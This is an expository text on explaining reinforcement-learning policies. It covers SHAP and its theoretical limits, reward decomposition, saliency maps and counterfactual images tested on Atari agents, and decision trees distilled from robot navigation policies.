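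The experiment's way of removing features can create impossible inputs. For example, fixing the swimmer's angle at its average while the rotation speed keeps changing describes a body that rotates without its angle changing. Some of the lost return may come from such inputs rather than from the missing information. The retrained hoppers help to separate the two effects, but Engelhardt and colleagues ran that demanding check for only one task. Noise in the SHAP calculation is a less likely cause. The test used 1,000 background states, which supply values for missing features, and they had found that as few as five gave errors well below the usual spread of the SHAP values.

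SHAP values can mislead when read over time. As the swimmer moves, one feature's contribution to a motor command swings from strongly positive to strongly negative within a few steps. This happens because the contributions must add up to the difference between the command and the average command, so when the command reverses, the largest contributions reverse with it. The swing doesn't mean that the feature's role has changed.

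### A theorem about what attributions cannot reveal

Some limits would remain even with better approximations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, using only the attributions to infer how a model responds to changes in a feature near the current input is, in the worst case, no better than guessing. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. The theorem also requires that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

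A correct attribution may not distinguish between robots that respond in opposite ways to a small change in input. For example, two hypothetical robots have the distance of free floor ahead as their only input. Both drive at 1.0 m/s with 4 m free and at 0.6 m/s with 2 m. With 4 m as the baseline, any complete method must give the 2 m reading an attribution of −0.4 for both robots, because no other feature can share the difference. The first robot slows down steadily as an obstacle gets closer. The second does the same over most of the range, but speeds up between 1.5 m and 2.5 m to get past. If someone pushes a chair from 2 m away to 1.9 m, the first robot slows down and the second speeds up.

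With more features, a method has some freedom in how it divides the total among them. A function can change a model's responses close to the current input but have attributions of zero there. If the method is linear, adding this function to the model changes how the model behaves when the chair moves but leaves every attribution the same. A rule that uses the attributions to detect a certain response may therefore report it in 80% of the models that have it and also in 80% of the models that don't.

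For a navigation policy, the theorem shows that a SHAP value alone can't reliably indicate what the robot would do if the chair were slightly closer. Such inferences may still hold for particular robots. For example, if an engineer already knows that a robot never speeds up when an obstacle gets closer, the second robot is impossible and the attribution becomes more informative. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradients behind the outlines in virtual reality, because they are not complete attributions. They directly measure the response to a very small change.

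Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running the model repeatedly to find out. The question about the chair can also be answered directly this way, by moving the chair 10 cm in the simulator and computing the speed again.

### The purpose of a left turn

Suppose an attribution method credits a robot's left turn mostly to the chair in front of it, and deleting the chair confirms this. The robot may have turned to avoid a collision or because the left side offered a quicker way round. The current inputs are the same in both cases, so the attribution can't distinguish between these reasons. SVERL's attributions for the return obtained come closer to doing so because they show how much the chair reading added to the return, but they don't show whether that gain came from arriving sooner or from not crashing.

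Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the different kinds of reward apart during training. Instead of a single action value Q, the agent learns one for each kind of reward, and it chooses the action with the highest total. With one term for progress towards the goal and one for collisions, the total is

Q(s, a) = Q_progress(s, a) + Q_collision(s, a)

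Suppose that the robot in front of the chair has these estimates:

| Expected points | Turn left | Go straight | Left minus straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Collisions | −0.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.0 | +1.5 |

The robot turns left because it predicts that it will lose 2.5 fewer points to collisions, which outweighs the 1.0 point it loses by taking longer. If the penalty for a collision is 20 points and discounting is ignored, the turn lowers the estimated risk of a crash from 15% to 2.5%. A second robot with differences of +2.5 for progress and −1.0 for collisions would also turn left with a total advantage of 1.5, but it would do so to save time and at a higher risk of a crash, which matters to people nearby.

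The comparison also sets the chosen action against a specific alternative, as many why-questions do. When there are more rewards, such as the lidar robot's six terms, the explanation has to select among them. Juozapaitis and colleagues select the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.

The separate values have to refer to the same future behaviour. If the collision estimate assumed that the robot would do nothing from now on but avoid obstacles, and the progress estimate assumed that it would race to the goal, their sum would describe no robot at all. The update for each kind of reward c therefore uses the next action that is best overall:

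Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α(r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*) − Q_c(s, a))

Here r_c is the reward of kind c, and a* is the action in s′ with the highest total over all kinds.

The method works only if the designers can split the reward into terms that mean something to people, an assumption that Beechey and colleagues avoid in their framework. The lidar robot's rewards would meet this condition, but a single overall score from a human judge would not. The values are also predictions, so if the robot has wrongly learned that passing close to chairs is safe, it will crash even though the table correctly shows why it went straight.

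How faithful the explanation is depends on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that computes the total values and takes the action with the highest one acts on the numbers in the table. The lidar robot and the drone instead take their commands from a separate policy network. Splitting their value networks by reward would show what training favoured, but the policy network might not have followed it exactly. An engineer could check whether the policy's command has the highest total value, but this would not show whether the policy network represents a future collision.

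The decomposed values don't identify the inputs behind them, so it helps to combine them with feature attribution. Calculating Shapley values for the collision term alone, for example, would show which lidar readings raised the estimated risk. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's contributions to the separate terms would add up to its contribution to the total.

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2022) train additional models alongside the policy without changing it. These models, called influence predictors, each learn how one source of reward affects the agent in different states. When a user asks why the agent did not take another route, the software compares the influences on the two routes and describes the difference in words. For a robot, the answer might be that the other route passes closer to the stairs, where it had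 fallen during training. In two studies, people who received these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who received other standard types of explanation.

This approach also needs distinct sources of reward and access to the training process, so nobody can apply it to a finished robot whose training they cannot repeat. The policy never uses the influence predictors when it chooses an action. The predictors learn from the same experience as the policy, so the two are likely to agree in common situations, but an accident may happen in a rare one. An investigator would first have to measure how often the predictors favour the policy's action in situations like the accident, because the users' success at guessing is little evidence of how well the predictors match the policy there.

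## Saliency maps and counterfactual images tested on Atari agents

Researchers have tested how agents that play Atari games respond to changes in the scene, such as the removal of an object. The teams behind the lidar robot's outlines and the drone's explanations did not test their machines by removing objects. Atari games are video games of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Breakout and Space Invaders. An Atari agent is a neural network that receives the screen's pixels and chooses a joystick action. Like the robots, it learns by trial and error, usually with game points as its reward.

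### Editing and replaying a scene

Games make good test cases because an experimenter can change one thing and leave everything else unchanged. That is hard in a real room, where a robot never starts twice from exactly the same position. ToyBox, a rewritten version of several Atari games, stores the position of every object as a number. When the experimenter changes a number, the program redraws the screen by the game's own rules. Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, are also deterministic, which means the same start and the same actions always lead to the same game.

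Atari agents are harder to explain than lidar-based policies in one respect, because a single pixel means little on its own, while a lidar reading is a distance with a unit. An 80 by 80 pixel screen has 6,400 of these inputs. The usual explanation is a saliency map laid over the screen, and the viewer has to identify the objects in its bright regions, such as a ball or a ghost.

### Blurring one patch at a time

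Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a way to make saliency maps without gradients. Their method blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network again and measures how much its output changes. It then restores the patch and repeats the process five pixels further along, taking 256 runs to cover the screen. They preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and a colour that were not in the picture. Blurring a patch that contains the ball in Pong, for example, makes the ball's position less certain.

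The saliency of a patch centred at (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ Σ [uₐ(I) − uₐ(I′)]²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the blurred patch, and uₐ is the network's raw score for action a, before the scores are turned into probabilities. The sum runs over all the actions. Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 0.5 and 1.6. The saliency of that patch is ½ × (1.0 + 0 + 0.36), or 0.68, and the agent's preferred action changes from left to right. If blurring another patch raises all three scores by 1, the action probabilities and the agent's choice stay the same, but that patch has a saliency of 1.5 and appears brighter on the map than the ball.

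The same calculation on the agent's estimate of its return gives a second map, which shows what affects the prediction.

To test the method on a known flaw, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player while a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen revealed the expert's next action. For control agents, the same pixels held random values. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but in all three games they tried, the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them. They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind. The share who picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy was 35.5% without the maps and 58.1% with them.

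Greydanus and colleagues' interpretation of a strong Pong agent is less certain. The agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency map was bright over the agent's paddle and dark over the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of actions. However, their agents remember earlier frames and the method blurs only the latest one, so an agent that remembered the ball's path could produce the same map. Diverting the ball mid-flight and checking whether the paddle followed would help to decide between the two explanations.

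### Forty-six claims and three tests

Few researchers tested the claims they based on saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about game-playing agents, with 46 such claims in total. In every claim, the researchers took a bright region to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three. One of the three was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to have memorised its route. When the researchers put an extra pellet right next to the route, the agent went past without eating it, which supported the claim.

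Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a fixed form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, which results in a certain behaviour. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a gap right through the wall lets the ball score rapidly from behind. In the fixed form, the popular claim that agents aim for this gap becomes "The bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it."

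If the rewritten claim is right and the map is bright because the agent recognises tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when an experimenter moves it. The experimenter has to move it within the game itself, because a blur or a painted patch creates a screen the game could never produce. The edit must also preserve the tunnel. Shifting the whole wall sideways does this, but a less careful edit might change several relevant things at once.

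### Moving bricks, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar. They made three kinds of saliency map for each agent by blurring parts of the screen, computing gradients, or painting over whole objects.

In Breakout, the brightness in the saliency map depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. It faded when the researchers shifted the wall of bricks to the left and grew when they shifted it to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and the paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. It did not return in a mirror image of the scene either.

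This result is stronger evidence against the saliency map than against the claim about the agent. Atrey and colleagues measured how the saliency changed, but not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at tunnels anywhere on the screen even if its saliency map were bright for only some of them. Counting how often the ball entered the tunnel at each position would test the behaviour directly.

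In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright in the saliency maps as the agent's own figure. One possible reason is that the agent uses the score as a clock. In a deterministic game, each score occurs at about the same point on a successful route, so the agent could choose its next move based on the score. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changes altered how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the score was about as bright in the saliency maps as in normal games.

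The map correctly showed that the score mattered, which few people would have guessed. But it didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm. For the maps made by painting over objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, while its appendix lists only one as insignificant. Either way they are weak, since even the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

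The third experiment began with an impression that enemies in Amidar look brighter as they approach the player. If this were so, the maps would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues compared brightness with distance over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved the enemies closer or further away. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies are brighter. The blur maps gave these values:

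| Enemy | Correlation in normal play | Correlation after moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

In normal play, all five correlations are statistically significant, so the impression has some basis. When the experimenters control the distance, only the correlation for enemy 1 remains significant. Something that tends to accompany closeness, such as the enemy's position in the maze, may have caused most of the pattern. The experiment had more data for enemy 1 than for the others, so it could have missed equally weak effects for them. The other two kinds of saliency map showed no meaningful effect of distance either.

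### Why a bright region is not yet a concept

If blurring a region of the screen changes the agent's output, the saliency map shows that something about those pixels affected it, but not which feature mattered. In Breakout, the pixels of a tunnel form a gap in the wall, but they are also a dark column at a particular place on the screen, a spot the ball may be about to reach, and a sign that the game is well advanced. Blurring them disturbs all of these together. The viewer interprets the region as a tunnel because that is what a human player would be looking at.

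The hint pixels worked as a test because they didn't have this ambiguity. They stayed in one place and carried only one piece of information, so finding the place was enough to identify the defect. A navigation robot with a camera has the same ambiguity as the Breakout agent. If its saliency map highlights a doorway, the policy could be recognising doorways, or it could be steering towards a vertical edge or a patch of light. Testing the robot at a doorway with different lighting would help distinguish these possibilities.

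Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps help generate hypotheses but do not confirm them. Their experiments date from 2019 and cover one small agent per game, so the numbers may not carry over to newer policies, but the argument about pixels and concepts does not depend on network size. Research on robots has since moved towards the same kind of test. For example, *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) reruns whole tasks.

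### Saliency maps of randomised agents

Testing every highlighted object takes work, so it helps to rule out bad methods first. The weight-randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues used on image classifiers can do this. They illustrate it with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient, which serves as the explanation, is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied this test to agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 screens from each game. They compared five methods that hide or alter parts of the screen:

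| Method | How it finds important regions | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Slides a single-coloured square over the screen | Passed |
| RISE | Hides many random combinations of regions | Passed |
| SARFA | Measures effects specific to the chosen action | Passed |
| LIME | Switches segments of the screen on and off and fits a simple model | Passed on two of three similarity measures |
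| Noise Sensitivity (the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues) | Blurs one patch at a time | Depended little on the output layer |

The weakness of the blur method is serious because the output layer turns everything the network has computed into a choice of action. To find its cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but measuring only the chosen action's score, instead of summing over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. The sum registers any general change in the scores, including the uniform rise in the example above, which leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

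LIME's poor result on the remaining measure, which compares the edges in two maps, is probably harmless. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same value, and the segments stay the same when the weights change, so the edges in its maps fall along the same borders.

Huber and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy by starting from a fully hidden screen and uncovering 84 pixels (about 1.2%) at a time, beginning with those that a map ranked highest. With a good map, the agent's score for its original action should recover quickly. They measured this score as the action's estimated return and as its advantage, which is how much that return exceeds the agent's average expected return in that state.

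No method did well in every test. When the researchers hid pixels with black, SARFA was best at finding the ones that the advantage depended on in three of the four games. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 1.70, compared with 0.06 for a random map. When they hid pixels with random noise instead, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random map −0.22. SARFA's score rose to 1.12 when the researchers also used noise to make its maps, so each map mostly described the agent's sensitivity to one way of hiding pixels. Simple occlusion and RISE did better than SARFA on the estimated return. All the other methods regularly highlighted the game score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. The game score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but is usually little help in choosing which way to move.

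Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier's maps and reports that the maps change considerably. This agrees with the earlier finding that many methods pass the test, but it adds no evidence about agents.

### Pictures of what would change the action

A counterfactual image alters the scene as little as possible so that the agent would choose another action. It therefore shows what would have to be different, while a saliency map only marks a region. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man takes a long route to a pill, and a ghost is near the direct route. If she takes the direct route when only the ghost is removed from the image, she was probably avoiding it. If she still takes the long route, the ghost was not the reason. Counterfactual images suit people who ask "Why left and not right?", but Saulières notes that such methods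 remain under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

A screen has too many pixels to try every change, so *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) uses trained networks to draw the altered screen. One network, the encoder, compresses a frame into 16 numbers and is penalised during training if they reveal what the agent would do. Another, the generator, redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Because the 16 numbers contain little information about the action, the generator has to rely on the probabilities to draw the parts of the frame that affect the agent's choice.

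To explain a decision, the software takes the values in the agent's last hidden layer and looks for similar values that would make the agent prefer a different action. It does this by minimising

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

Here z₀ is a compressed version of the layer's actual values, z is the altered version, and π(z, a′) is the probability that the agent would take the new action a′. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. The generator then produces an image from the new action probabilities and the original frame's 16 numbers. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moved left and fired, and the image in which it would move right had one fewer enemy.

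### Finding the agent that cannot see its own ship

Olson and colleagues tested whether these pictures help people find a planted defect. They trained two Space Invaders agents, one of which couldn't see the part of the screen with the player's green ship. The flawed agent learned to score almost as well as the normal one. Sixty people without expertise in machine learning watched a video of each agent, said which one was malfunctioning and guessed what it couldn't see. They then studied ten screens with explanations for each agent and answered again.

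Half of the participants saw the generated pictures. The other half saw the most similar moment, as measured by the agent's hidden layer, from 25 million recorded steps in which the agent had taken a different action.

| | Found the flawed agent, before | Found the flawed agent, after | Named the flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Similar recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

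Nobody had named the flaw correctly from the videos alone. The generated pictures worked because the flawed agent's ship stayed in the same place in all of them while other objects changed. The recorded frames were real but often differed from the original in many ways, such as having many extra enemies, and sometimes the ship had moved too. The fall from 63% to 47% is not statistically significant, and 17% is close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

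The task was easier than a real inspection because the participants knew that exactly one agent was defective and that it was blind to one of four objects. An engineer inspecting a robot may not know whether it has a fault, or what kind. The researchers also used a stronger setting when they trained the picture generator for the flawed agent, to make the changes easier to see, so the two sets of pictures differed in the generator's training as well as in the agent.

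### When the generated picture is wrong

A counterfactual image implies that the agent would act differently if the screen looked like this. An experimenter can check that by giving the picture to the agent. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, did so for the method of Olson and colleagues and for a new one of their own. The table gives the share of pictures in which the agent took the action it was supposed to take:

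| Agent | Method of Olson and colleagues | *GANterfactual-RL* |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, normal reward | 28% | 59% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, reward for power pills only | 20% | 49% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, reward for surviving | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its own ship | 17% | 53% |

The two agents in the bottom rows come from the planted-defect study. Space Invaders has six actions, so there are five alternatives to the one the agent chose. If the test covered all five equally, a method that drew the same picture for every alternative could score up to 20%. The older method did no better. Its generator learns only which screens tend to go with which action probabilities, and its training never requires the agent to respond to the finished picture in the intended way.

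The people in the study nevertheless drew the right conclusion from these pictures. They saw over many examples that the ship never changed, which was accurate information about the flawed agent even though most of the pictures were wrong about individual decisions. A certifier could use a set of such pictures to look for an object the agent ignores, but an investigator could not rely on any one of them to learn what would have prevented a particular crash.

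*GANterfactual-RL* sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose in them and trains a network to make frames from one group look like frames from another. The network is trained to produce realistic pictures that fit the intended action and that it can convert back into the original. During training, a second network that imitates the agent determines whether a picture fits the action, so a picture can pass this test and still fail with the real agent. When the researchers tested the pictures on the real agents, they supplied four copies of one picture instead of the four successive frames the agents normally receive. Some pictures may have failed because nothing moves across the four copies.

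The generated images are not always realistic. In the game Seaquest, one of the images by Olson and colleagues contains two submarines, although the player only ever has one, and small objects such as bullets sometimes disappear. When 30 people rated how genuine screens looked on a scale from 1 to 6, the generated ones averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97. Even a realistic image can fail to change the agent's action, and an image can also change the action through pixel alterations too small for anyone to see, which are sometimes enough to mislead a network.

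More accurate counterfactual images helped people understand agents' strategies. *GANterfactual-RL* tested its images on 81 participants against those from the older method and against the original screens alone. Participants had to name the object that mattered most to each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. They averaged 1.65 correct answers out of 3 with the new images, 1.18 with the older ones and 0.80 with only the original screens. The new images did not make participants better at choosing the right agent for a goal such as surviving longer, which also requires knowing which strategy suits the game. They also did not make participants more satisfied with the explanations. Participants who saw only the original screens were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older images, so a satisfaction survey would have ranked the options wrongly.

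Even a picture that passes the check may contain changes unrelated to the new action. On the Ms. Pac-Man screens, the older method altered about two thirds of the pixel values, most of them very slightly. If a ghost disappears and a row of pellets shifts in the same picture, the viewer will probably attribute the new action to the ghost's disappearance. Deleting only the ghost in the game and running the agent again would show whether that is right. Remman and Lekkas ran an equivalent test on their lidar robot by placing a real second box in front of it. Software for such a robot can search directly over the positions of boxes and chairs, so it need not generate scenes that could not exist.

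## Decision trees extracted from navigation policies

A decision tree shows every step from inputs to action, whereas a saliency map or a list of Shapley values leaves people to work out how the network combines its inputs. Each branching node compares a feature with a threshold, for instance whether the goal is more than 2 m away, and the result determines which node comes next. The path ends at a leaf, which contains the action. In policy distillation, engineers train a simpler model, such as a tree, to copy a trained network. They can then use the tree either to explain the network or to replace it.

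### Training a tree on its own mistakes

One way to copy a network is to fit a decision tree to states and actions recorded while the network drives the robot. CART, a standard algorithm for fitting trees, finds the test that best separates the actions, splits the data there and repeats the search on each part. But the tree will make small mistakes, and a few in a row may take the robot closer to a wall than the network ever drove. The recordings contain no example of how to get away from a wall that close.

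*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that collects the examples missing from recordings of the network. It first fits a tree to those recordings. The tree then chooses the actions, and VIPER runs the network on every state the tree reaches to record what the network would have done. VIPER adds these examples to the earlier ones, uses CART to fit a new tree to a sample of them all, and repeats the cycle. At the end, it keeps the tree that earns the highest reward in test runs.

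An older method, DAGGER, already worked this way. VIPER adds a weight for each state, because some mistakes cost more than others:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

The weight is the gap between the network's state value V(s) and the action value Q(s, a) of the worst available action. The chance that an example enters the training sample is proportional to its weight. Two invented states show the effect:

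| State | Q, forward | Q, left | Q, right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Chair 40 cm ahead | −14.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 20.0 |

Suppose the data contain 1,000 states like the first and ten like the second. A tree with a single leaf that always drives forward would match the network in 99% of them and hit the chair every time. Sampling by weight gives the two groups equal shares (1,000 × 0.2 = 10 × 20), so about half of the training sample shows the chair, and CART has to separate the two situations. The weight depends on the worst action, even if the tree would never choose it. Going right instead of left at the chair would lose only 0.5 points, but the state still has a weight of 20.

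For networks that output action probabilities instead of Q values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of Q, so a state counts as critical if the network assigns some action a probability near zero.

In Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as features instead of pixels, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that won every point, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes. However, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of equal size played Pong about equally well with or without VIPER's weights. They suggest several possible reasons, including that their trees can compare two features in one test. The advantage of weighting may therefore depend on the kind of tree and network.

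### Reading a path aloud

Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021), in *XAI-N*, applied this family of methods to a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles and pedestrians. Its lidar covers 240 degrees. The software divides this area into ten 24-degree columns and seven rows that reach 4 m from the robot, and records which cells contain something. The three most recent scans give 210 features, and the goal's distance, the goal's direction and the robot's previous action bring the total to 213. The robot has six actions: drive straight ahead, forward and left, or forward and right; rotate left or right; or stay still.

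A path through such a tree can be put into words as an explanation. In an invented example, the path applies when something is 1 to 2 m away in the column just right of straight ahead, the same cell was occupied two scans earlier, the column just left of straight ahead is clear at that distance, the goal is no more than 30 degrees to the right, and the previous action was not "rotate right". It ends at a leaf containing "forward and left". The explanation would be "The robot is bearing left because something is in the way on the right, it was there a moment ago, there is space on the left, and the goal is not far to the right."

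If this tree drives the robot, changing any of the other 208 features would have left the command the same. No attribution method in the earlier cases could guarantee this. But the path doesn't show that all five conditions were necessary. If the leaf on the other side of the last test also contains "forward and left", the previous action made no difference, and the sentence should leave it out. An engineer can check this by changing one feature at a time and following the tree to the new leaf. The wording can also imply more than the tests establish. "It was there a moment ago" suggests a stationary object, although one person may have left the cell and another entered it.

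### A tree that crashed where the network did not

Roth and colleagues tested the network, an extracted tree and an edited version of the tree in a layout not used in training. They deliberately chose a tree that still oscillated a lot, swinging the robot alternately towards and away from obstacles.

| Policy | Reward per step | Runs with a crash | Runs with oscillation | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
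| Network | 0.226 | 0% | 100% | 9.94 m |
| Extracted tree | −0.276 | 67% | 95% | 8.18 m |
| Edited tree | 0.241 | 4% | 6% | 8.29 m |

Roth and colleagues attribute the crashes to imperfect imitation. One possible cause is that the tree had few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, since they describe collecting the data with the network driving. The path lengths include only runs that reached the goal, so the tree's shorter paths don't make up for its crashes.

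In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) collected examples from several scenarios instead of one, such as a scene with fixed obstacles and another with moving ones. They hoped this would give the tree more examples of situations in which a mistake has serious consequences. They tested trees on a Jackal and a Turtlebot indoors, among furniture and walking people, and on a larger Clearpath Husky on uneven ground outdoors. One task in the simulated comparison was to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal, and the other was to leave a room, find a particular person in a warehouse and follow them.

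| Task and policy | Reward per step | Nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, network | 0.29 | – | – |
| Obstacle avoidance, VIPER with one scenario | 0.23 | 2,651 | 25 |
| Obstacle avoidance, MSVIPER | 0.30 | 411 | 16 |
| Find and follow, network | 0.464 | – | – |
| Find and follow, VIPER with one scenario | 0.097 | 2,073 | 22 |
| Find and follow, MSVIPER | 0.19 | 1,681 | 20 |

For obstacle avoidance, the MSVIPER tree is less than a sixth the size of the VIPER tree and gets about the same reward as the network. The paper gives no margin of error, so the tree's lead of 0.01 over the network means little. In the harder task, MSVIPER gets nearly double VIPER's reward but only 41% of the network's.

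The published MSVIPER algorithm collects data only while the network controls the robot, and it does not weight examples by how much a wrong action would reduce reward. It therefore lacks both features that distinguish VIPER from plain copying. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the tree may consequently encounter states unlike its training examples.

### Editing leaves instead of retraining

Changing the action in one leaf of a decision tree affects only the states that lead to that leaf, whereas changing one weight in a network can alter its commands in many situations. Both papers use this locality to repair faults without further training.

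A frozen robot stands still in front of obstacles that will never move. The software can find the leaves responsible without running the robot, by searching for leaves whose action is "stay still" and whose conditions allow the obstacles to be stationary over all three scans. It replaces that action with a rotation on the spot, to the left if most of the obstacles are on the right and otherwise to the right. After rotating, the robot has a new view and usually reaches a different leaf. A leaf can cover both a parked cart and a passing pedestrian, so the edit may also remove some sensible stops, but rotating on the spot doesn't drive the robot into anyone.

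Oscillation is a pattern over time, so it cannot be detected from a single leaf. The software therefore runs the tree in the simulator and checks for alternating left and right turns. When it finds them, it marks the leaves that produced the last few commands. It can then slow down a marked leaf's action, or split the leaf so that only the states in which the robot oscillated get the slower action.

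| Fault | Method | Nodes changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | XAI-N | 30 of 621 | 28% of runs | 0% |
| Freezing | MSVIPER | 12 of 319 | 100% of trials | 5% |
| Oscillation indoors | MSVIPER | 11 of 1,429 | 96% | 6% |
| Oscillation score outdoors | MSVIPER | 2 of 17 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Vibration score outdoors | MSVIPER | 1 of 17 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

These edits also serve as interventions. In the XAI-N test, slowing the actions in 11 leaves and leaving the rest of the tree unchanged reduced the crash rate from 67% to 4%. Fast commands in those leaves had therefore caused most of the crashes, although the test doesn't show which of the 11 leaves contributed.

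Editing the tree to fix one fault can also make the robot worse at something else. When following a person, the robot sometimes got in their way. The XAI-N software changed 381 of the tree's 1,559 nodes to stop this, and the average path length grew from 9.45 to 17.3. A person still has to decide whether the extra distance is acceptable and define in code what counts as a fault.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

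If the network still controls the robot, the tree is a surrogate, and its explanations are limited by its fidelity, which is how often it chooses the same action as the network. The network had no crashes in the XAI-N test, so when the tree hits an obstacle, its decision path explains the collision exactly but would be a false explanation of the network's behavior, since the network would have avoided the obstacle. Even where the two agree, they may rely on different features, as the invented robot and its obstacle-based surrogate did.

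MSVIPER's rewards of 0.30 and 0.29 don't show how faithful the tree is, because Roth and colleagues don't report how often it chose the same action as the network. Bastani and colleagues prove that a copy's reward can be almost unrelated to how often it agrees with the original policy. In one version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy goes left, turns off just before the end and earns 30 points. A copy that always goes left differs from it only at the turn-off, but earns nothing because it misses the turn. A copy that always goes right earns 29.5 points at the other end, even though it disagrees with the best policy in every state except the last one in the corridor.

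*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that a tree distilled for a simulated lunar lander did much better than the network it was meant to imitate. To do so, the tree must have chosen different actions from the network, at least at some critical moments. The paper suggests that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The higher score is a good reason to use the tree as a controller, but it also suggests that the tree is a poor guide to the network's decisions.

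Other researchers report how often the tree and the original network agree. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network into a tree of 199 nodes that selected the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. In more than a fifth of states, the tree therefore explains an action that the network did not rank first. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures task success and command similarity separately, which avoids mistaking one for the other.

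If the extracted tree controls the robot directly, its explanations are faithful, because the path through the tree is the calculation that produced the command. Engineers can also prove properties of the robot's behaviour. In a simplified version of Pong, both a network and a 31-node tree distilled from it played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues combined the tree's rules with the game's equations of motion and used Z3, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true, to search for any start that leads to a loss. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The network did not have this fault. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree with a safer action for that case, and Z3 then confirmed that the tree never loses from any start in the range they examined. The proof covers only the tree, and the network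 may have other faults that its perfect test score did not reveal.

For obstacle avoidance, replacing the network with MSVIPER's tree apparently doesn't reduce performance. For finding and following a person, it would reduce the reward by more than half, so an operator would have to give up either performance or exact explanations. MSVIPER also requires a fixed list of actions, so a robot with continuous speeds would first have to be limited to a few preset ones.

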